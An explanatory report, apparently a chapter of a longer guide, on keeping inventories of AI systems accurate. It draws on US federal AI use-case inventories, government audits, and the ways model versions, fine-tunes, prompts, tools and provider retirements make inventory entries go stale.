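At Metro Bank, a few staff recognised the error while working with consultants on flow charts for classifying loans, a project unrelated to the reporting team's work. They did not explain the details to senior management until 24 August 2018, almost three months later. A competitor's announcement prompted Anthropic's July review, and Anthropic found the missing transcripts because it had promised to share files with an outside organisation. None of these discoveries came from a routine inventory check.

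When an inventory keeper notices in a monthly review that a model's approval has lapsed, the firm fixes the problem and has no reason to publish anything. Only failures become public, and mostly those that were large, involved a regulator or affected outsiders. The evidence therefore leaves out the successes that would show the value of a good inventory, and their absence doesn't mean that routine checks don't work.

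For the same reason, these cases cannot show how often poor records lead to losses. Anthropic does give a total number of test runs, 141,006, and its three July incidents involved six of them, or about one in 23,500. But that rate covers only a certain kind of incident in one company's cybersecurity tests, and most firms do not ask their models to break into systems. It also doesn't show how many of the tests had inaccurate records, since a model could finish its task without ever using a connection that nobody knew about.

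The companies that can describe such incidents in detail are also those that kept detailed logs. If the insurer had kept no log for its assistant, a wrong letter might have looked like one employee's mistake, and the insurer would have had no incident to report.

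## Government AI inventories compared from year to year

Companies rarely publish their inventories, so outsiders cannot tell how well they maintain them, but anyone can compare two editions of a public inventory. The US federal AI inventory offers the most to compare because it covers dozens of agencies, and researchers now have three usable editions.

A December 2020 executive order first required federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, and Congress made the requirement law two years later. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, sends agencies a questionnaire and combines their answers into one file. Each entry describes a "use case", which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines as a specific scenario in which AI serves an agency's work. The Department of Defense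 and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

### The first editions

Agencies were slow to publish the AI inventories required of them. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, which Dipto Das and three colleagues published in November 2026, recounts the early studies, including a 2023 Stanford study by Lawrence, Cui and Ho that found roughly half or more of the agencies had not published theirs.

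The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 23 large civilian agencies for *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Twenty of them together reported about 1,200 uses of AI, but only five gave complete information on every use. The other 15 agencies' inventories had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Some omitted whether a system was in development or already in use, and two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. The Department of Homeland Security responded to the audit with its 2023 inventory, but GAO still found gaps in it.

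Each of these studies examined only one edition of an inventory, so it could show that the inventory was poor but not how quickly a good entry goes out of date.

### Why the totals grew

Das and colleagues counted 710 entries in the 2023 federal inventory, 2,133 in the 2024 inventory and 3,611 in the 2025 inventory. The increase depends heavily on what one counts, so the totals alone don't measure how fast the government adopted AI.

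| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reported in the press | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Total counted by Das and colleagues | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| The same count without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |

The first row comes from GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The article's lower total for 2024 may come from an early version of the CIO Council's inventory file. The Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) describes the file as current on 16 December 2024, and agencies may have added entries later.

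NASA's inventory grew from 18 entries to 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, that NASA's use of AI had not changed much, but that the agency had started to include research and development projects (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The Department of Justice listed 241 entries in 2024. The department gives the increase as 1,507%, which means it had listed only 15 the year before.

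Some of the growth also came from agencies finding systems they already had. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the internal inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, which had 126 active uses in June 2025. The IRS had started 43 AI uses before it published its first inventory in August 2022, but did not add them to its internal list until 2023 or later. Another 11 took one to two years or longer to appear. The IRS began work on one late entry, a system for spotting employees who might misuse IRS data, in November 2022 but did not add it to the inventory until June 2025.

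A rising total can therefore be a good sign, since the inventory keeper may be finding unlisted items. If staff keep building new systems, a stable total could be a bad sign. Finding out whether anyone is maintaining the list requires following individual entries.

### Matching entries without identifiers

A persistent identifier is a label that stays with one item through renaming, changes and successive editions. If every federal entry had one, a spreadsheet could match entries across editions in seconds. In the 2023 file, the identifiers ended with the year. The 2024 file had no identifier column. Most identifiers in the 2025 file had a different format from those of 2023, and 704 entries, or 19%, had no identifier. Das and colleagues could not match any entries by identifier.

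OMB asks for an identifier with each entry and forbids agencies from reusing the identifier of a retired system. But it lets agencies remove the identifier column from the files they publish. According to FedScoop, some agencies do not maintain the identifiers at all.

Das and colleagues had to work from the text of the entries instead:

1. They compared entries only within the same agency, and removed differences in capital letters and punctuation, and the term "AI", from the titles.
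2. They accepted pairs with identical titles. Where several entries shared a title, they used the name of the bureau, a unit within the agency, to tell them apart. They also accepted pairs in which one long title began with the other.
3. They scored every remaining pair from 0 to 1 for the similarity of its titles (T), descriptions (D) and bureaus (B), and combined these into a total score: S = 0.72T + 0.20D + 0.08B.
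4. An algorithm chose the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest combined score.
5. Das reviewed the pairs that scored at least 0.48 and had sufficiently similar text, and accepted, rejected or marked each as uncertain.

The review was necessary because scores near the threshold do not separate good matches from bad ones. "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" scored 0.51 for their titles and 0.18 for their descriptions. If both entries named the same bureau, the total is 0.72 × 0.51 + 0.20 × 0.18 + 0.08 × 1, or about 0.48. Das rejected that pair but accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", which scored only 0.51.

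| Editions | Matched uses | Share of the earlier edition | Share of the later edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 254 | 36% | 12% |
| 2024 and 2025 | 1,332 | 62% | 37% |
| All three | 150 | 21% | 4% |

The method therefore found no successor for 456 of the 710 entries in the 2023 edition, or for 801 of the 2,133 in the 2024 edition. This does not mean the agencies had retired all these systems, because the method can miss a renamed system. If the imaginary insurer published its inventory and renamed its claims letter assistant "Policyholder reply drafter", the old and new titles would have no words in common. Even a perfect match on description and department would add only 0.28 to the score, so a reviewer would never see the pair.

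An agency can merge two entries, split one, or move a system to another bureau. Rule changes also remove entries. According to GAO, the government required agencies to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. In 2025, agencies could report common commercial tools collectively instead of individually.

The study's figures suggest that the method missed many matches. Das and colleagues also matched the 2023 and 2025 editions directly and found 227 pairs. About 83 of these had no complete chain of matches through 2024. Either the agencies left those systems out of the 2024 edition, or they described them so differently that the method missed a match.

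Retired systems provide another check on the matching. Under OMB's definition, an agency should mark a use as retired only if it was in the previous year's inventory, so every retired entry in 2025 should have a match in 2024. FedScoop puts retired uses at roughly 9% of the 2025 inventory, or about 325 entries. Das and colleagues matched 258 retired entries, about 79% of that number. If they missed other entries at the same rate, about 1,680 of the 2,133 uses listed in 2024 would also have been in the 2025 inventory, which is 79% rather than the 62% they matched. This estimate is rough because the 9% is rounded and some agencies may have used the label loosely.

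### How quickly entries go out of date

The matched entries provide a count of how many needed an update within a year, which the spreadsheet case reports lack. Das and colleagues grouped each use by its stage of development in 2024 and again in 2025.

| Stage in 2024 | Matched entries | Same stage in 2025 | Retired by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In development | 543 | 269 (50%) | 128 (24%) |
| Pilot | 171 | 62 (36%) | 29 (17%) |
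| In use | 584 | 450 (77%) | 80 (14%) |

At this rate, an agency with 100 AI systems in use would have about 14 dead entries if it didn't update its inventory for a year. The problem is larger for projects still in development, which agencies abandon more often. Of the 1,261 entries with a clear stage in both years, 459 (36%) had moved to a different stage, so their stage field would have been wrong after a year without updates.

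These rates could be too low, because an agency that dropped a retired system from its inventory without noting the retirement left no entry to match. They could also be too high if some agencies used the 2025 edition to clear out projects that had stopped long before. They describe federal agencies in a year of large staff cuts, and a bank's figures might be different. Still, a yearly review seems too infrequent for AI, particularly for projects in development.

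Under OMB's rules, agencies list a retired use in one more edition, marked as retired, and can then leave it out. This keeps the list short, but retired systems sometimes return. Of the 26 matched uses that agencies had marked as retired in 2024, three were back in 2025, one as a pilot and two in full use. If the agencies had already deleted those entries, the systems might have looked new.

### Changes in classification

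Agencies have to answer more questions about systems that could seriously affect people. In 2024 they classified such systems as affecting rights, safety or both. In 2025 OMB replaced these categories with a single "high-impact" class, and agencies had to answer questions about testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals only for deployed systems in that class.

Das and colleagues matched 272 uses that agencies had classified in 2024 as affecting rights or safety. Of these, 228 became high-impact and 44 (16%) did not. The 44 fell into two groups with different rules:

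- Agencies moved 16 uses to a category for systems that they presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. They had to explain these decisions.
- They moved 28 uses straight to "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and gave none for 18 of them.

Even a required explanation could be uninformative. Across the 2025 inventory, 109 entries explained why a system that seemed high-impact was not, but they used only 69 distinct texts. The Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its explanations. One of these was for LexisNexis Accurint, which the department had stopped classifying as affecting rights even though it described the system's outputs in identical words in both years.

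Some of these changes may have been correct, since the definition had changed and a second look can show that a system was first classified too cautiously. But a reader can't tell a careful correction from an attempt to avoid the extra questions, because either one leaves the agency with a shorter form to fill in. Spreadsheet owners who rated their own files had a similar incentive.

### Answers that depend on the agency

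Das and colleagues also compared answers to the same questions in 2024 and 2025, using only entries that required answers in both years. They counted an answer as gained if it replaced a blank and as lost if a blank replaced it. Two departments, Justice and Veterans Affairs (VA), accounted for most of the changes.

| Question | Entries compared | Answers gained | Gained at Justice | Answers lost | Lost at VA |
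|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data did the agency use to train or test the system? | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |
| Does it involve personal information? | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| Does it have a security authorisation? | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |

The Department of Justice left the question about personal information blank for every entry that had to answer it in 2024, and for none in 2025. It is very unlikely that a hundred systems there changed in the same way in the same year. Someone at the department probably decided to fill in the form properly. At VA, by contrast, the entry for a system that predicts which patients will need more care lost its description of the data used and its list of the personal characteristics taken into account. Nothing in the inventory suggests that the system itself had changed.

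Whether an entry gained or lost information depended more on which agency had filled it in than on the system it described. This is probably the study's most useful result for anyone who runs an inventory. A central team might therefore improve entries more by helping two departments than by sending reminders to every owner.

After a deadline in April 2026, VA filled in the blank risk management answers for most systems and moved the other systems to categories that did not require those answers, according to news coverage that Das and colleagues cite.

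Complete answers can also be wrong. At the Department of the Interior, about 75% of the matched entries were listed as having a security authorisation in 2024, but about 88% were listed as having none in 2025. The authorisation may apply to a larger computer system that includes the AI, so the answers may have changed because a different person read the question differently.

### What the entries say about human oversight

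In 2024, OMB asked agencies whether a system could take a significant action without direct human involvement, and over 60% of the answers were "no". The 2025 questionnaire had a new question about whether the agency had trained the operators of high-impact systems. Agencies reported this training as in place for only 18.1% of the deployed high-impact entries. Justice listed it as in progress for all of its entries, and VA left the question blank for all of its own.

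The wording of an entry can also change a system's apparent role. VA uses Nediser to draft radiology reports. In 2024 the department compared Nediser to a trainee radiologist whose drafts a senior doctor reviews, but in 2025 the department wrote only that a human is always "in the loop". Both descriptions may be accurate, but the 2024 one is more useful because it identifies who checks the draft.

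Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made a more serious change to its entry for Hurricane Score, which estimated how likely a person was to abscond during an immigration case. In 2024 the agency reported an established way to contest the result, but in 2025 it reported that the law ruled out an appeal. It did not explain the change, and someone who read only the 2025 inventory would not know about it.

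### Corrections between editions

OMB encourages agencies to update their public inventories during the year. The Department of Homeland Security did so in July 2026, three months after the April deadline for bringing high-impact systems into line with OMB's rules. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the new version with January's and found several kinds of change:

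- The department marked four systems as retired, including Hurricane Score and a tool for screening résumés.
- It deleted the entry for AskTSA, an assistant for answering travellers' questions, without giving a reason. The tool had been in use since December 2024.
- It listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as in use since June 2025. In January the same tool had been listed as not yet deployed.
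- It moved a licence plate reader from full use back to a pilot and removed its answers about safeguards, again without a reason.

The update made the inventory more accurate in at least some respects, and few agencies attempt one. It also shows that a yearly edition can miss tools that start and end between editions. ICE first used its résumé tool in January 2026 and had retired it by July. If a similar tool had run from February to November, an agency that updated its list only in December might never have recorded it as in use.

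Readers could identify these changes only because someone had kept the January version. In an earlier investigation, FedScoop used a copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, to establish that Homeland Security had added an entry in late July. The Department of Transportation deleted a reference from its inventory during that reporting. An agency could spare outsiders this work by keeping old versions online with a dated list of changes.

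### What auditors found inside agencies

Someone comparing public editions of an inventory cannot find a system missing from all of them, but auditors can, because they have access to staff, contracts and internal records.

In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration found that the agency's AI inventory omitted a pilot programme for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. Managers disagreed, although the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency had published its first inventory only in March 2026. Officials told GAO (2026) that they could not determine why there had been no earlier ones, because they lacked documentation and the responsible staff had changed.

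GAO found AI tools missing from the IRS's internal inventory as well as its public one. The agency's criminal investigators used several AI tools from contractors to gather information online. The people responsible knew that the IRS had rules on AI but did not realise that the rules applied to contracted tools. In another case, officials did not know that ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities for the IRS, used AI to do it, so reminding them to report AI tools would not have produced an entry.

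The IRS could have looked for such tools in its contracts, but procurement staff had not reviewed the existing contracts. They said that contracts describe the result the agency wants and may never mention AI. An official who had tested keyword searches still thought they were feasible. Such a search would miss some tools, but it would take little effort, and the inventory keeper could ask the contractor when the wording was unclear.

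GAO also found problems in 62 of the existing entries. More than a quarter of the listed uses had no expected benefit recorded, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development. The team that maintained the inventory had lost over three-quarters of its staff in 2025. It stopped its quality reviews and began to accept entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because it considered a partial entry better than none. That was a sensible choice for a team with so few people, and the partial entries resemble the short ones that could supplement a bank's full entries. But nobody had time to ask for the missing information later. The departures also made it harder for the remaining staff to know whether a system was active, paused or cancelled.

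Avoiding duplicate work is one of the better reasons to keep the list current. The audit describes two IRS units that had each built a system to analyse the same tax form. Officials responsible for one system told GAO they might have saved time and money if they had known about the other sooner. People have a reason to consult an inventory that helps them avoid such duplication, and those who consult it are more likely to notice its mistakes.

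### Public inventories in other countries

Amsterdam and Helsinki started some of the first city registers of AI in 2020. Das and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that by 2024 a report for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had identified 69 active public repositories of government algorithms worldwide. Few of the studies they cite followed a register over time.

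Research on Dutch organisations found that their register management was immature and varied widely. In Germany, Peljto and colleagues found that two register platforms published no obligation to update entries and kept no earlier versions, so an outsider cannot tell whether an entry is a week or three years old. Canada plans to replace its 2025 federal register with a second one by the end of 2026. Das and colleagues expect the same difficulties there unless the government adds persistent identifiers and records which questions have changed.

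The United Kingdom has the longest relevant experience, because its lists of business-critical models go back to the 2013 review described earlier and can include spreadsheets. The National Audit Office found that most departments had let their public lists lapse, although all said they still had internal registers.

### What a persistent identifier can fix

Das and colleagues recommend that every federal entry carry a public identifier, with links between entries that an agency has renamed, merged, split or moved. They also want agencies to keep earlier answers and retired entries visible, and to give reasons for reclassifying a system.

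An organisation could do the same for its private inventory with little effort. Suppose the imaginary insurer gives its letter assistant the number 41. If the insurer later splits it into one assistant for claims and another for complaints, these could become 52 and 53, each with a note that it came from 41. The insurer would never reuse 41. Someone investigating an old letter could then find the right entry, even if nobody remembered the assistant's original name.

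An identifier does not help with an item missing from the inventory, and it cannot correct a wrongly recorded owner. The organisation also has to agree on what should get its own identifier. GAO found one IRS entry that covered two independent tools, one for translating computer code and the other for answering questions about it. GAO thought they should have separate entries, but the IRS considered them one use because staff used both in the same work. They also disagreed about an entry for a system that the IRS had built to select tax returns for research and that two more units now used to choose whom to audit.

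### Lists of uses and the models behind them

A public inventory also omits many systems on the internal one. In December 2024 the IRS had 107 uses on its internal inventory and published 49 of them (46%). Agencies may withhold sensitive systems and some research, so a low share isn't evidence of poor upkeep. But outsiders who compare editions see only part of the list, and the rest may be better or worse maintained.

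OMB's consolidated reporting leaves out more, because agencies can report 20 common tasks, such as drafting documents and writing code, without describing each use. In 2025, 37 of the 45 agencies in the consolidated file named Microsoft Copilot, but the form did not collect information on what data their staff gave it or who checked the results. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* also gives an estimated number of licences for each category. This indicates scale, though some licence holders may never open the program.

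Even a full entry describes a use of AI rather than a model, and a single use at the IRS may involve several models. OMB's 2025 form has fields for the supplier, the general type of AI and the data used to train or test it, but none for the name or version of the base model, the instructions an agency has given it, or the tools it can call. A supplier could replace the model behind fifty federal systems without making any of their entries incorrect. If the supplier then announced a serious fault in the new model, the public inventory would not show which systems to check.

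## What counts as one AI model: weights, fine-tunes, prompts and tools

An agency would have to record each AI system's parts as well as its purpose to know which systems such a fault affects. This mattered less for spreadsheet inventories, because anyone who opens the imaginary insurer's flood claims calculator can read its formulas. The insurer's letter assistant has several parts, and some are much harder to inspect.

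The model's weights are the hardest part to examine. They are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and they determine how the model responds. The assistant's weights are on the provider's servers, where the insurer can use them but not look at them. Even if the insurer had a copy, nobody could check the numbers one by one as an auditor checks spreadsheet formulas.

### Six changes to one assistant

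Suppose the assistant changes six times in a year. The insurer has a file-based inventory, which it updates by scanning its own drives and servers.

| Change | Who makes it | Can the insurer see it? | Would a file-based inventory notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base model behind the same name | The provider | Only through the provider's announcements or its own tests | No |
| New fine-tune | The insurer's data scientists | Yes | Perhaps, from a new training file or a new model name in the settings |
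| New adapter (small add-on weights) | The data scientists or a supplier | Yes, if its own staff made it | Only if the adapter is on the insurer's servers and the scan looks for such files |
| Edited instructions | Someone in claims systems | Yes | Yes if the text is in a file, no if it is in a database or on the provider's website |
| New tool | A developer | Yes, but not later changes to a tool that another company runs | Perhaps, from the program's code |
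| Changed safety filter | The provider | Rarely | No |

The insurer's own staff usually make the middle four changes. Like changes to a spreadsheet, these are known to someone on staff, and the difficulty is getting that person to tell the inventory keeper. The first and last changes may happen without anyone at the insurer knowing. S. Whitlock, the assistant's owner, could ask everyone who works on it, attest in good faith that nothing has changed, and still be wrong because the provider replaced the model a week earlier.

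An adapter changes how a base model behaves without changing the model's original weights. In low-rank adaptation, a widely used method, the developer adds the product of two much thinner grids of numbers, B and A, to a large grid of weights, W, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many.

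A scan for very large files would find the base model but could easily miss the adapter. A server can also hold several adapters and choose one for each request, so the insurer could have separate assistants for claims and complaints that share nearly all their weights. If a developer instead merges an adapter into the base model, the result is a new full-sized file with no label showing what went into it.

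Instructions are easier to track when developers keep them with the rest of a program, because software teams normally record every change to their code. Some OpenAI customers kept their instructions on the company's servers as reusable prompts. OpenAI scheduled that service to end on 30 November 2026 and advises customers to move the text into their own code, where an inventory keeper who can search the code should find it more easily.

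Tools can change while an agent is working. Since 30 October 2026, developers using OpenAI's Agents API have been able to replace an agent's whole list of tools during a session, according to the company's *Changelog*. Some of the new tools take effect the next time the software calls the model. An inventory entry that lists an agent's tools could therefore be out of date within hours, and a developer who adds a tool temporarily would probably not think of it as a change to the agent.

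A safety filter is often a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs. If the provider tightened its filter against questions about poisons, the letter assistant might stop drafting replies to farmers whose pesticide store had flooded. Staff would notice the missing drafts, but they would have no obvious way to tell whether the filter change or a fault in the fine-tune had caused the problem.

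### Names that stay fixed and names that move

Developers choose a hosted model by putting its name in each request. An inventory keeper can copy that name into the entry, but the provider's rules determine whether it identifies one set of weights.

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes two kinds of name for Claude models. A model ID refers to one pinned version, or snapshot, and Anthropic gives any updated model a new ID. An alias points to the most recent snapshot in a series. The two can look alike because Anthropic stopped putting dates in IDs with the 4.6 generation. For example, `claude-opus-4-6` is a pinned ID, while `claude-opus-4-5` is an alias for a version whose full ID ends in 20251101. In 2025 Anthropic recommended dated versions for production use, so an inventory keeper who learned then to distrust undated names would now reject some that are pinned.

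The name `chat-latest` refers to a model currently in use in ChatGPT, and OpenAI intends that model to change. OpenAI introduced the name on 28 May 2026 and updated the model behind it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. If the letter assistant had used `chat-latest`, two of those updates would have come after its review on 20 July. OpenAI explains on the model's page, *chat-latest*, that snapshots let customers lock in a version, but the only snapshot it lists is `chat-latest` itself, so a firm that uses this name can't stay on the August model. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6 models for production instead. The default snapshot in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has no date either, so a missing date does not show that the model behind a name will change.

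The same short name can also mean different models at the same time. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the alias `sonnet` in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, selects Sonnet 5.5 for customers who connect directly to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.6 for those who use Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud, and Sonnet 4.5 for those who use Amazon Bedrock, a separate service that Amazon runs. Two departments with identical settings could therefore be using models a generation apart, so the keeper would need to record the platform along with the name.

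Software can replace a pinned model ID with an alias whose target can change. Some Claude Code users had the pinned ID `claude-fable-5` saved in their personal settings. When they installed a later version and connected directly to Anthropic, Claude Code changed the setting to the alias `fable`, which now points to Fable 5.1, and showed a short notice once. It did not change settings that an organisation manages centrally, which is a good reason to set the model there.

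Some parts of a system can also change while the model's pinned name stays the same. Anthropic keeps the weights behind an ID fixed, but it can update the request router, the safety classifiers (a kind of filter) and the sampling logic that selects each word. It acknowledges that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI made a larger change to two models without renaming them. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a fault in how both models received images and advised customers who work with images to repeat their evaluations.

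The date of a model's last test is therefore worth recording next to its name in the inventory. If a firm had approved GPT-6 Sol on 23 September for reading photographs of storm damage, its test result would have been out of date two days later, even though the name in its inventory was still correct.

### Retirement notices

Providers also withdraw models, on dates they announce in advance. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster schedule.

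Anthropic's table of past retirements shows how quickly the base model field goes out of date. Anthropic retired eight models between 5 January and 30 November 2026. Counting from the date in each model's ID, they lasted from 12 to about 25 months, with a median of between 13 and 14 months. A firm that pinned one of these models on its first day would typically have had to replace it shortly after the firm's first annual review. Most firms adopt a model after its first day, so they have less time before it is retired.

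Annual reviews are also a poor way to catch a 60-day retirement notice, because a review date unrelated to the provider's schedule falls within the notice period only about one time in six. The provider's email is a better alert, but it may not reach the person who keeps the inventory. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own API (the connection through which software sends requests) and tells firms on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Amazon Bedrock and one of the two Google services set their own retirement dates, so the same model can be retired on one platform and still work on another.

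Even customers who receive a notice can be unsure what it covers. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asks about a notice that OpenAI would shut down four dated GPT-5 models on 10 December 2026. The customer used one of them and could not tell whether its undated name would still work. Anthropic specified in its notices for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 that the retirement includes the undated name.

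A fine-tune also depends on its base model. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same schedule as their base model, so an insurer with twelve fine-tunes of one base model could lose all twelve on one day. An inventory that lists them only by product name would not show that they share a base model.

These retirements make AI easier to track than spreadsheets were in one respect. Spreadsheets have no announced end date, and an entry for one that is no longer used can stay in an inventory for years. A retired model stops working, so somebody has to act. That person is usually a developer, though, and the quickest repair is to put a new model name in the code, which doesn't require a change to the inventory.

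The keeper can check the inventory against the provider's usage records. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and by API key, the password a program uses to identify itself. If the insurer gives each system its own key, the comparison takes a few minutes. If six systems share a key, the export shows which models they use but not which systems use each one.

### One model sold under two names

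Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Fable and Mythos have separate model IDs.

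Fable's safeguards make the count more complicated, because a different model often answers the requests they flag. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the usual arrangement, in which Opus 4.8 answers requests flagged for cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers those flagged for biology. Customers who connect their own software have to set up this fallback themselves.

Suppose the imaginary insurer has four uses for Fable 5.2, all with the fallback set up, and its security team has access to Mythos 5.2 to test the company's defences. The number of entries the insurer needs depends on what its inventory lists.

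| What the inventory lists | Number of entries | What it would help the insurer do |
|---|---|---|
| Models that it selected, counted by weights | 1 | Find everything affected by a fault in the shared weights |
| Model names | 2 | Check who has access to the version with fewer restrictions |
| Models that may answer a request | 3 | Plan for the retirement of Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 |
| Uses | 5 | Find the owner and the approved purpose |

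Each of these counts is correct, but an inventory that uses only one will leave out information. If the insurer had a single entry for the shared weights, it might treat the security team's approval as covering everyone. If it listed only the five uses, naming just Fable or Mythos in each entry, a reader who learned of a fault in Mythos would have no reason to check the four Fable systems built on the same weights.

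The fallback also affects how the insurer investigates mistakes. Suppose the actuaries use Fable 5.2 to study how an epidemic would affect travel insurance, and one answer is badly wrong. The biology safeguard may have sent that request to Opus 5. The inventory would correctly list Fable 5.2, but the insurer would need a log of that request to find out which model had answered.

### Chinese models inside American products

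The developer of Fable and Mythos states publicly that the two products share a model. Many firms build on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but nobody has to state which model a product was built on.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The report is political, and its Republican chairs want American firms to stop relying on these models, but they obtained internal documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. One of their main findings is that these models are already widely used, but much of this use is hard to track. The chairs point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing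 its origin.

Airbnb's assistant is the clearest example of a model whose origin ordinary checks could miss. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the committees' finding that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on an American-based provider's servers. One of them is an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. A customer would see Airbnb's assistant, and a scan of network traffic might show a connection to an American server. Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one, so a search of its purchasing records for Alibaba would presumably have found nothing. The engineers who built the assistant know which base model it uses, so the inventory keeper's best chance of recording it is a compulsory field that they complete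 when they build it.

It is less clear how hard such models would be to remove. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports a warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the foreword, the chairs say this about foreign technology embedded in American networks generally, and their examples include the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. They write that replacing AI models in particular "can take months of work". Both could be true, since one company can change a model in months while a whole economy takes years. The foreword cites no measurements for either figure.

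An inventory that recorded base models would make it faster to find the products, which is the first part of that work. It would also help firms with no concerns about China. The chairs note that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and a firm can only comply if it knows which models it has.

A firm that runs its own copy of a model has more control over when it changes than a customer of a hosted service does. Alibaba can't alter the copy of Qwen that Airbnb downloaded, so the weights stay the same until someone at Airbnb or its provider changes them. The insurer knows who made its assistant's base model but depends on the provider to keep it unchanged.

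### Family trees on Hugging Face

Most open-weight models are on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. Someone who uploads a fine-tune can name the model it came from. Researchers can use this information to build a family tree, with a base model at the root and its fine-tunes as descendants.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covered 1.86 million models and compared the descriptions and other published details of related ones. Models in the same family resembled one another, but two fine-tunes of the same parent tended to be more alike than a parent and its fine-tune. Licences often changed from one generation to the next, and many of these changes violated the parent's terms. The descriptions also became shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text.

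The details of a base model are therefore a poor substitute for those of its fine-tune. The insurer could easily copy a mistake if it took the licence from the page of the fine-tune it had downloaded. Checking the licence of every model that the fine-tune was derived from would be safer, provided that those models are known.

Fine-tuned models on Hugging Face may often lack a recorded link to the model they were built from. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a registry of agents, compares Hugging Face with older sites for downloading software packages. Those sites rely on machine-readable lists of what each package needs. On Hugging Face, some descriptions name the original model or the data, but these links are neither mandatory nor in a standard form. The paper does not measure how many links are missing. A study based on published links can't count the missing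 ones reliably either, because a fine-tune with no named parent looks the same as a model trained from scratch.

Family trees also don't show when a new model was trained on an existing model's answers. The new model may pick up much of the existing one's behaviour without containing any of its weights. According to the House chairs, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models for this purpose. A new model trained this way would be a root in a family tree, and "base model: none" would be an accurate inventory entry for it.

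### What a hash can identify

A firm that has a model's file can calculate its cryptographic hash, a short code that a standard formula produces from the file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 formula produces a 64-character code from a file of any size. Identical files always produce the same code, but changing a single number among billions produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with matching codes.

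A keeper could record the hash of each model file and have software recalculate it every week. If the hash still matches, the file has not changed, even if someone has renamed it. The keeper could also compare the hash with the one the original developer published to confirm, for example, that a file called "support-model-final" is an exact copy of a particular version of Qwen.

Comparing hashes works only for exact copies. A fine-tune of Qwen has a hash unrelated to Qwen's, so the hash can't show where the model came from. Firms also often compress a model by storing its weights with less precision, which is called quantisation. The compressed model may behave almost identically, but its hash will be new. Adapters cause the opposite error. If a developer at the insurer loaded an adapter alongside an unchanged base model, the base model's hash would match every week even though the assistant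 behaved differently. The keeper would also have to hash the adapter, the instructions and the settings that determine which tools the assistant can use.

Someone who has two model files can compare their weights to check whether the models are related. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model tends to remain much closer to its base model than to any other model. The comparison can identify an undeclared base model, as long as the two models have a similar structure and the likely base model is among the files available.

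For a hosted model, the insurer has no file to hash. Hashing the model's name would detect a change to the name but not to the model.

### Whether a hosted service runs the model it names

A customer can still test a hosted model by its answers. Models choose words partly at random, so the same question gets different answers, but each model has its own tendencies. A statistical fingerprint is a record of how often a model gives particular answers to a fixed set of questions.

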